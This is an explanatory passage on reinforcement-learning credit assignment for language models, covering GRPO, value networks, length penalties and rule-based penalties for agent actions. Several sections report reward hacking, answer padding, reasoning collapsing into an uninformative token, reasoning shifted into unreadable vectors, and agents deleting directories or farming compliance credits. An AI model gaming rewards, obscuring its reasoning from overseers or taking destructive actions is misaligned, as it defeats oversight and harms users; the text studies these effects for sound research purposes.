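Most reinforcement learning for language models changes the policy directly, making tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A token's advantage is its action value minus the value of the state. With deterministic transitions and no reward until the end, this equals the change in value, $V(s') - V(s)$. In the example, the starting model's advantage is $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ for approach A and $0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$ for approach B. Over a whole answer, the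 advantages add up to $R - V(\text{prompt})$, and *OPPO* (2026) describes credit assignment as the problem of dividing this total among the tokens.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not try to divide it. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and every token in answer $i$ receives the group-relative advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{spread}(R)},$$

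where the spread is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers out of ten are right, the mean is 0.2 and the spread is 0.4, so each right answer gets $0.8/0.4 = 2$ and each wrong one gets $-0.2/0.4 = -0.5$. If all ten are right or all ten are wrong, the group teaches the model nothing. A close relative, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other answers and doesn't divide by the spread.

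With large groups, GRPO's group-relative credit is right on average up to a scale factor, but the credit from any single answer is noisy. For example, when a wrong answer begins with approach A, GRPO gives every token −0.5, even though choosing A was a good move, worth 0.3, and the mistake came later. Half of the answers that begin with A are right, and their tokens get 2, so the choice of A receives $(2 - 0.5)/2 = 0.75$ on average. Only a tenth of the answers that begin with B are right, so B's average is $0.1 \times 2 - 0.9 \times 0.5 = -0.25$. These averages are the true advantages of 0.3 and −0.1 divided by the spread of 0.4.

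*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) proposes how this averaging happens inside the network. Tokens that appear in both right and wrong answers receive opposite updates, which cancel, while tokens specific to right answers are reinforced. The paper also reports that right and wrong answers had very similar proportions of tokens whose probability rose, even though their advantages had opposite signs.

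### Trained value networks

The older approach is to train a second network to predict the value of every half-written answer. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm of this type, combines its temporal-difference errors $\delta$ into an advantage estimate:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + w\,\delta_{t+1} + w^2\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

At $w = 1$ the estimate uses the full return, and at $w = 0$ it relies entirely on the next predicted value. (Most papers write $\lambda$ for $w$.) The value network has to be about as large as the language model itself, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), and removing the need for this network was GRPO's main contribution.

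*VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, examines why standard PPO fails on long chains of reasoning. Developers usually start the value network from a reward model, which was trained to score only finished answers, so it gives misleading values for unfinished ones. With the common setting $w = 0.95$, the final reward has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, about 0.006, a hundred tokens before the end. The network therefore learns almost entirely from its own bad estimates, which makes them hard to correct.

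VAPO first trains the value network on complete answers from a fixed policy, and keeps $w = 1$ for the network's targets. For the policy's advantages, $w$ rises with answer length, from 0.98 at 1,000 tokens to 0.998 at 10,000. The scores below are for AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, and all methods started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. DAPO is an improved version of GRPO.

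| Method | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
| GRPO | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without pre-training the value network | 11 |
| VAPO without separate $w$ for network and policy | 33 |
| VAPO without adjusting $w$ to length | 45 |
| VAPO without imitating its own correct answers | 54 |

A badly trained value network is clearly much worse than none. The evidence that a well-trained one beats group-relative advantage is weaker than VAPO's 10-point lead over DAPO suggests, because about 6 of those points depend on the imitation term, which doesn't use value estimates. *VAPO* mentions another project that trained a value network on full returns and only matched GRPO and DAPO. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) lists the accuracy of the value estimates among VAPO's open theoretical problems.

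Larger networks don't seem to solve this. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained value networks with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, to predict the values of one fixed model. The errors were similar at all sizes and varied sharply between runs. Shan and colleagues suggest that judging a half-finished solution can take more sequential reasoning than a single pass through a network allows.

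Their alternative is a language model that reasons in writing about the unfinished answer before rating its chance of success from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the average success rate of the model writing the answer. Even GPT-5 predicted values poorly without enough information about that model, as expected if a stronger model is more likely to succeed from the same partial answer. In training on maths problems, this method eventually outperformed both ordinary value networks and group-relative methods. But it must write a separate assessment for each segment of each answer, so its advantage over the same number of training steps may not hold for the same amount of computation.

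Value networks can predict quantities other than correctness. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives every token the same small penalty and trains a network to predict the discounted sum of the remaining penalties, which indicates how much text is still to come.

### Step-scoring reward models

A process reward model gives a score after each step of a solution. Its training labels come from people who mark individual steps or from repeated attempts to finish the solution from each step, and both methods are expensive.

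Pan and colleagues write the return as the sum of the step scores, which changes the task by rewarding extra steps. If every sound step scores 0.9, a three-step solution earns 2.7 and a ten-step solution earns 9. The model can then increase its return by padding its answers, just as an agent can by continuing to collect a survival reward. Rewarding only the change in score from one step to the next avoids this, because the changes add up to the final score minus the initial score, as in potential-based shaping. If the scores estimate the chance of success, these changes are estimated advantages.

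Shan and colleagues object that step-scoring models stay fixed during training, often generalise poorly and are highly vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce steps that score well but aren't good. They argue that a value network is safer because it serves only as a baseline, so its errors don't change the expected objective. That holds exactly at $w = 1$, but with a smaller $w$, errors in the value network bias the updates, as standard PPO's score of 5 illustrates.

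### Finer credit without a value network

Several methods from 2026 keep GRPO's groups but vary the credit within an answer. VIMPO, by Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, starts from a version of the log-ratio equation that uses ordinary expected values. Let $k_t$ be the log-ratio term for token $t$ minus its average over all possible tokens in that state. The value after the last token must be zero, so VIMPO trains the model to reduce

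$$\tfrac12\Big[\sum_t k_t - \big(R - \text{mean}(R)\big)\Big]^2 ,$$

and uses $k_t$ as the advantage of token $t$. The language model thus supplies its own value estimates. Starting from a 4-billion-parameter model, Kang and colleagues report higher accuracy than GRPO on four maths benchmarks, with the larger gains on competition problems. When they flipped 25% of the rewards at random, both methods got worse, but VIMPO lost less. They tuned VIMPO's two additional settings and gave both methods the same learning rate, which may favour VIMPO slightly.

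*ProbePO* (October 2026) measures values at a few selected points in an answer by sampling continuations from them. It then shifts credit between the answer's segments without changing the average advantage GRPO gave the answer. The paper reports that this consistently outperforms GRPO across three models and six benchmarks.

Researchers disagree about whether language models need value estimates. *ARCA* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which methods without a value network matched or beat those with one when training on human preferences. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from other reinforcement-learning tasks that group averages are generally not enough to replace a value network. It also notes that PPO and even simpler methods do unexpectedly well on language models, and concludes that the group average can't fully explain GRPO's success.

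## Length and action penalties in reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and reinforcement learning tends to make that working longer. Every token costs computing time, so many developers subtract a length penalty of $\alpha$ per token. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the value of a half-written answer is

$$V(s) = \Pr(\text{right} \mid s) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[N \mid s],$$

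where $N$ is the number of tokens still to come. This has the same form as $g - cn$ in the corridor, except that the model may never reach the goal and the distance depends on chance.

### When to stop writing

Suppose first that training can change only when the model stops, not what it writes until then. Let $p(s)$ be the chance that the answer is right if the model gives it now. Leaving out the few tokens of the answer itself, the Bellman optimality equation compares stopping with writing one more token:

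$$V^*(s) = \max\big\{\, p(s),\;\; -\alpha + \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] \,\big\}$$

If $m$ more tokens would raise the chance of a right answer from $p_0$ to $p_m$, they are worth writing when

$$p_m - p_0 > \alpha m .$$

At $\alpha = 0.0001$, the penalty for 2,000 more tokens is 0.20. If those tokens raise the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.90, they add only 0.10 to the expected reward, so the model should stop. Continuing would be worthwhile only if $\alpha$ were below 0.00005. The tokens already written don't affect this choice, because their penalty applies whether or not the model continues.

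The comparison has to cover every possible $m$. Suppose the next 500 tokens only set up an equation and don't raise the chance of success, but 2,000 tokens raise it from 0.5 to 0.9. The 2,000 tokens gain 0.40 for a penalty of 0.20, so a model that evaluated only the next 500 tokens would stop too soon.

The model can also decide how much to write as it goes. Suppose it has an answer with a 0.80 chance of being right, and 300 tokens of checking would reveal any mistake. If it finds one, it can use another 1,000 tokens for a new attempt that succeeds 70% of the time. It needs the new attempt in only a fifth of cases, so the plan uses 500 tokens on average, which carries a penalty of 0.05, and its value is $0.80 + 0.2 \times 0.7 - 0.05 = 0.89$. Writing all 1,300 tokens every time would lower the value to 0.81.

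Under the same rule, the model does better by giving up on hard problems. If 6,000 tokens of work would solve a problem 40% of the time and an immediate guess is always wrong, working has a value of $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$ and guessing has a value of about 0. Guessing is then the better policy, just as taking the nearby failure exit was for an agent far from its goal.

Applying the length penalty only to right answers removes this incentive. The reward is then $1 - \alpha L$ for a right answer of $L$ tokens and 0 for any wrong one, so working on the hard problem has an expected reward of $0.4 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.16$. However, long wrong answers are no longer penalized for their length. The benefit of writing more also now depends on the tokens already written, because they reduce the reward for a right answer. Suppose 1,000 more tokens raise the chance of a right answer from 0.80 to 0.90. At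 the start of an answer, they raise the expected reward from 0.80 to $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, but after 5,000 tokens they lower it from $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$ to $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$.

### Learning how much text is left

The stopping rule needs predictions of the chance of success and the remaining length. The Length Value Model of Zhang and colleagues predicts a discounted version of the remaining length. Each token has a reward of $-(1-\gamma)$, so with $n$ tokens left the return is $-(1 - \gamma^{n})$, which lies between −1 and 0. At $\gamma = 0.999$ it is −0.39 with 500 tokens left and −0.86 with 2,000 left. The training data need no human labels, because the number of tokens remaining is known at every point in a finished answer. Full returns worked better as training targets than bootstrapped ones.

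When the remaining length is uncertain, converting the predicted discounted return back into tokens gives less than the expected number of remaining tokens. If an answer will run for either 100 or 3,000 more tokens with equal probability, the average is 1,550, but the converted number is only 739. This happens because the discounted return is convex in length, so very long continuations are hardly worse than long ones. The same convexity makes a discounted agent gamble. A stopping rule that used the converted number would therefore underestimate the penalty for continuing.

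The predictions work well for steering a finished model. During generation, Zhang and colleagues shift probability towards tokens with higher predicted values, which lead to shorter continuations. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, with answers of around 200 tokens, the steered model solved about 63%, compared with 6% under a hard token budget. The largest version (32 billion parameters) could also predict an answer's length from the prompt alone, with an average error of about 10% for maths and 17% for general instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the predictions as a baseline or a shaping potential in reinforcement learning, but leave those experiments to future work.

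### How group-relative advantage changes the penalty

The stopping rule describes the best policy for a given $\alpha$. Training with group-relative advantages can apply a very different penalty. Suppose every answer in a group is right, so that answer $i$ has a reward of $1 - \alpha L_i$. The average reward is $1 - \alpha \bar L$ and the spread is $\alpha\sigma_L$, where $\bar L$ and $\sigma_L$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths. The advantage is

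$$A_i = \frac{(1-\alpha L_i) - (1 - \alpha \bar L)}{\alpha\,\sigma_L} = \frac{\bar L - L_i}{\sigma_L},$$

and $\alpha$ has cancelled. Four right answers of 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether $\alpha$ is 0.1 or 0.0000001. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to the spread, which matters only when the penalty is smaller still.) Answers of 997, 999, 1,001 and 1,003 tokens get exactly the same advantages, so a difference of two tokens counts as much as one of two hundred.

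When a group contains both right and wrong answers, $\alpha$ has the effect the designer intended. Suppose the answers of 400 and 1,000 tokens are right and the other two are wrong. At $\alpha = 0.0001$, the right answers get advantages of 1.06 and 0.94. The shorter one leads by 0.12, compared with 2.68 when all four are right.

This makes the length penalty stronger as the model improves. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, when rewards are only 1 or 0, the size of a prompt's update is proportional to the spread $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, where $k$ of the $G$ answers are right. With 16 answers, the spread is 0.5 when half are right, 0.24 when one is right and 0 when all are right. Without a length penalty, a prompt that the model has mastered therefore stops contributing to training. Even a tiny length penalty makes it contribute again, but only by training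 the model to give shorter answers.

If every answer is wrong, the rewards are $-\alpha L_i$ and the advantages are the same as before. The update then favours the shortest wrong answer, on problems where the model may need to write more. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) proves this cancellation for two wrong answers and warns of a feedback loop. In a group of two, dividing by the group's own standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, so the advantages stay at 1 and −1. The advantage per token of difference grows without limit as the two lengths approach each other, but the advantage itself can't, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* claims it does.

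*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* recommends applying the length penalty only to right answers. All wrong answers then have a reward of 0, so an all-wrong group provides no training signal, but $\alpha$ still cancels in an all-right group when rewards are divided by the group's spread. Leaving out that division fixes both cases. At $\alpha = 0.0001$, the four answers then get 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03. A developer can also divide by the spread of a whole batch of prompts, or discard all-right and all-wrong groups as DAPO does, though that removes the easy problems on which shortening is safest.

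### Right answers that training discourages

Even without the division, a right answer can get a negative advantage. If a fraction $p$ of the group is right and every answer pays $\alpha$ per token, the average reward is $p - \alpha\bar L$, so a right answer has a positive advantage only if

$$\alpha\,(L_i - \bar L) < 1 - p .$$

At $\alpha = 0.0001$, a right answer can be up to 5,000 tokens longer than average when half the group is right, but only 625 tokens longer when 15 of 16 answers are right.

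*Think Twice* (2026), the developers' technical report on the Metis-1.6 model, describes meeting this problem in training. Right answers up to the median length of the group's right answers received a reward of 1, longer right answers received 0.5, and wrong answers received 0. If a fraction $p$ of the group's answers are right and half of those count as short, the average reward is $0.75p$, so every longer right answer falls below the average once $p$ exceeds two thirds. In a group with 12 of 16 right, for example, the average is 0.5625. The report describes these longer answers as being "punished for being right". Its remedy is to raise any negative advantage of a right answer to zero, which still favours short right answers and discourages wrong ones.

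*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) sets the penalty so that a correct answer of average length keeps an advantage of at least zero. The paper describes the stronger condition, that every correct answer keep a positive advantage, as too strict because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. Even the weaker condition can fail when every answer is correct.

The negative sign follows from the chosen rewards, since a designer who gives a long right answer 0.5 is treating it as half as good as a short one. With 0.9 instead of 0.5, long right answers would fall below average only when about 95% of the group was right. The main problem is that the update lowers the probability of the whole derivation, including steps that the model may need on harder problems.

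### Does a length penalty cost accuracy?

The proof for step penalties shows that when the plain penalty applies to every answer, raising $\alpha$ never increases the best policy's average answer length or its accuracy. Trained models don't always behave this way.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared three length-control methods under otherwise matched training. RLOO-LP charges only right answers, according to how their length compares with that of other right answers to the same prompt. DRPO gives shorter right answers more weight but always keeps their learning signal positive. ALP adjusts the penalty to the difficulty of the problem:

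$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{right}] - \alpha L \max\big(\text{acc},\, 1/G\big),$$

where acc is the fraction of the $G$ answers that are right. With 16 answers per prompt, each token costs 15 times as much when 15 are right as when one is.

Nohara and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with all three methods, and 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models with ALP only. In many cases, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. This was clearest for the 4-billion model on AIME 2024, where the best ALP setting scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while training without a penalty gave 19.5% with more than 12,000. Accuracy also rose and then fell with length on two programming benchmarks. For the 1.7-billion model, though, training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best ALP setting.

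A penalty can't improve the most accurate policy available, so in the AIME case training without a penalty had not found that policy. Nohara and colleagues attribute this failure to disagreement among sampled answers. When they sampled many answers to each problem, they found that as answers got longer, the most common answer was right on more problems, but a growing share of samples differed from it. Someone who takes a majority vote over many samples may therefore want longer reasoning than someone who takes a single answer. The models are small, and every run within a task had the same number of training steps, so the unpenalized model might have caught up with more training. The best penalty also varied between models and methods, so a developer still has to search for it.

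If the developer divides by each group's spread, ALP's adjustment for difficulty has no effect in a unanimous group, because the difficulty factor is the same for every answer and cancels along with $\alpha$. The formula as written also penalizes wrong answers. On a problem that the model never solves, the intended penalty is only a sixteenth of the full rate, but the division would restore it to full strength.

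Other penalties target particular kinds of text. In *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026) count words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". They use the count to estimate a problem's difficulty and to divide a fixed penalty between reflective words and total length. They penalise only correct answers. Over five maths benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 53.1% shorter and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points. A 7-billion-parameter model's answers became 35.0% shorter and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points. Yu and colleagues were motivated by the fact that wrong answers contain more reflection than right ones. This doesn't show that reflection causes mistakes, because hard problems lead to more of both, but the gains in accuracy suggest that much of the reflection was useless to these models.

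*VIG* (2026) gives a similar reason for treating tokens differently. In a model that reasons about images, longer chains had less information from the image per token (a correlation of −0.57), because the added text was mostly restatements and self-checks. Contrary to the paper's argument, a uniform length penalty can in principle target this text, because tokens that add nothing fail the stopping rule first at any $\alpha$. The difficulty is that group-relative advantage gives the useful and useless tokens of a long answer the same credit during training.

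The benefit of a finer penalty is less clear. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) started from a method that already penalizes individual tokens. It lowered the penalty by 10% for steps that set up the reasoning and raised it by 10% for exact repetitions. Answers became 3.13% shorter, from 7,188 tokens to 6,963, and accuracy stayed at about 62.07%. The higher penalty for repetition produced almost none of this reduction when used alone.

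### A penalty that removed the reasoning

A length penalty can also destroy the text it was meant to shorten. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that predicts a shopper's next search from recent clicks and purchases. The developers trained it from the same starting point with each of six different rewards. In the table, a hard failure is an unusable output, such as an empty query or one with an unsupported product name.

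| Reward | Quality (%) | Hard failures (%) | Outputs with written reasoning (%) | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 65.5 | 8.5 | 92.0 | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2 | 3.6 | 97.0 | 62 |
| Plain length penalty | 64.8 | 10.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Penalty only on good outputs above a fixed budget | 74.0 | 3.0 | 97.4 | 42 |
| Separate budget for each input | 75.2 | 2.7 | 97.0 | 24 |
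| Self-adjusting penalty weight | 75.7 | 2.6 | 97.6 | 20 |
| Penalty that multiplies quality, with rank protection | 78.6 | 1.6 | 98.5 | 14 |

With the plain penalty, quality initially reached 72.8% with a median of only 6 reasoning tokens. As training went on, the share of outputs with any written reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%, and quality fell below its starting level. Checking only length and fluency would have missed this decline, because the final queries still read well, scoring 0.81 for expression but only 0.39 for how well the shopper's behaviour supported them.

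According to the report, a short output may mean either an obvious request or a guess at a popular product, and a plain penalty rewards both. At a penalty of 0.01 per token, for example, a query of quality 0.8 with 60 tokens of reasoning earns 0.2, while a guess of quality 0.5 with no reasoning earns 0.5. The cancellation of $\alpha$ probably contributed too. The developers standardize rewards within each group, so when all the queries in a group are about equally good, length alone decides the advantages.

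The later designs compare lengths only among outputs that pass a quality threshold, and penalize only tokens above a budget. The budget is based on the shorter acceptable outputs for the same input, so difficult requests get larger budgets. The last design multiplies quality by a factor that shrinks with excess length. The report argues that multiplying can only reduce existing quality, whereas an added bonus can make up for missing quality. But multiplying can still rank a better output below a worse one. For example, a factor of 0.6 reduces a quality of 0.8 to 0.48, which is below an unpenalized 0.5. The design therefore also weakens the penalty whenever it would reverse a clear difference in quality.

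The quality score depends partly on a language model that also supplied part of the training reward, so some of these gains may reflect learning to produce what that model scores highly. The task also needs little reasoning, and a maths model that skipped its working would probably lose accuracy, and therefore reward, much sooner.

### Is shorter reasoning harder to read?

Developers and safety researchers read a model's written reasoning to find out how it reached an answer. This requires the text to be legible, so that a reader can follow it, and faithful, so that it reflects what produced the answer. A reward for the final answer minus a penalty of $\alpha$ per token includes no term for either property. A sentence that explains an abandoned approach may help a reader a great deal, but if it doesn't raise the chance of a right answer, it only lowers the total reward, so the penalty removes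 it along with the padding.

Removing padding helps readers. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that verbose reasoning is harder for weaker models to oversee and increases the mental load on people. It counts length, repetition and backtracking against legibility, and separately tests whether a weaker model can continue from a partly finished chain of reasoning. A penalty that shortens reasoning therefore improves legibility on the first set of measures almost by definition.

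In *ExpThink* (2026), one such method made words of doubt and backtracking 78.8% rarer, with "wait" down 86%, and cut the average number of reasoning steps from 218 to 81. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%, so most of the lost text was not needed for the answers. Answers to the easiest problems in a maths benchmark shrank by 79.8% and those to the hardest by 65.4%. It is less clear whether the shorter text is better for readers, because a "wait" shows where the model changed course and could help them find weak points in its argument.

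The most worrying evidence comes from the shopping model, whose reasoning shrank at one stage to a single token under the plain penalty. Deleting that token lowered quality by 11.08 points, but replacing it with one shuffled in from elsewhere changed quality by only 0.23 points. Quality depended on having a token in that position but hardly on which token it was, so reading it as a brief explanation would have been a mistake.

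Models can also work with text that people struggle to read. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) shows this for compressed input, though not for reasoning under a length penalty, and finds that very strong compression tends to make the model's own reasoning longer. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) let a model replace some of its written steps with vectors that are never converted into words. On two tasks about stories, this shortened the reasoning by 77–92% while keeping 69–96% of the improvement from ordinary reinforcement learning. If a developer penalizes only written tokens, such a model can reduce its penalty by moving its reasoning into these vectors, which people cannot read.

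None of these studies trains the same model with and without a length penalty and compares how faithful its reasoning is. The case that penalties reduce faithfulness therefore rests on the incentive and the one-token example. A penalty could also increase faithfulness by removing text that has no effect on the answer, so that a larger share of the remaining text does affect it.

### Penalizing an agent's actions

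Language models also act as agents that run commands, call software tools or make phone calls. The designer may care more about what such an agent does along the way than about how many steps it takes. If the reward depends only on success, a phone agent that settles a billing dispute by calling outside business hours still gets the full reward. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) combines a reward for the outcome with penalties for bad actions that a simple program can detect.

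When all the attempts in a group fail, any other difference in reward decides the group-relative update. This causes problems with length penalties, but the method uses it to discourage destructive commands, which are worth avoiding whether or not the attempt succeeds. A program checks each action against a set of rules. It subtracts a penalty on the tokens of an action that breaks a rule and gives a credit for complying with one, for example by reading a file before overwriting it. The method normalizes the outcome reward and the rule rewards separately before combining them.

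The main test used TerminalBench, where an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a real computer system. The rules flagged destructive actions such as deleting whole directories or dropping a database. Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with each reward:

| | Outcome reward only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Success rate | 0.122 | 0.097 |
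| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The difference in success is well within the variation between runs. The last row shows that the agent also didn't become passive, which was a real danger. If the rewards were simply added up, the outcome-only agent's behaviour would have a value of $0.122 - 3.71\lambda$. This is negative for any $\lambda$ above about 0.033, so the agent would have done better to do nothing.

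In a separate experiment, Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in the formal language Lean with no outcome reward, only a penalty for invalid proof steps. Success fell to essentially zero in all three runs, since attempting nothing avoids every penalty. When they added a credit for valid progress, still without the outcome reward, one run out of three avoided this collapse.

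Li and Shi draw four rules from their experiments:

1. Penalize specific actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress, because an agent that takes no steps takes no unproductive ones.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action.
4. Make sure that the agent sometimes tries the compliant action early in training, if necessary by showing it examples, and that it can't satisfy the check by trickery.

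The most striking evidence is for the last rule. In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file, or the write would silently fail. The untrained model never read the access file, so a credit for reading it never took effect, and every method based on rewards alone stayed at 0% success. A single demonstration raised success on new cases to 100%.

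The checks also have to be exact. In a customer-service task, Li and Shi compared using a fixed rule to check the model's actions with using a copy of the model as a judge. The judge caught every violation but wrongly flagged about 6% of actions. Training with the rule reduced violations to 0.38 per episode, while training with the judge left violations at 0.94 per episode and the success rate at zero.

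The credits are not potential-based shaping, because nothing is subtracted when the agent undoes or repeats a compliant action. An agent can therefore keep collecting them, as the bicycle rider did with progress rewards. Li and Shi saw a mild form of this when the credits stayed in place after the agent had learned to comply and episodes filled up with needless compliant steps. They recommend phasing the credits out. On software repair, an 8-billion-parameter agent learned to run tests far more often, which earned a credit, but still fixed essentially no bugs. The higher count of productive actions on TerminalBench may have a similar cause.

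Penalizing an agent for every step, the equivalent of a length penalty, made learning less efficient on a task with four linked stages. Rules unrelated to success can do more harm. In a simulated airline customer service task, general rules about the order of actions soon led the agent to do nothing. Rules taken from the airline's policies avoided this, but on average did no better than the outcome reward alone, because the hard part was working out which of several permitted changes the customer wanted.

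Li and Shi acknowledge that the TerminalBench result comes from a model that rarely solves the tasks, so it doesn't show whether a capable agent would keep its success rate under the same penalties. They wrote most of the rules by hand and tested the method on substitutes for live phone calls, because controlled experiments on live calls would be impractical. Li works for Pine AI, which builds such phone agents. A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Li and Shi's spoken direction. No independent group has yet confirmed the numbers.
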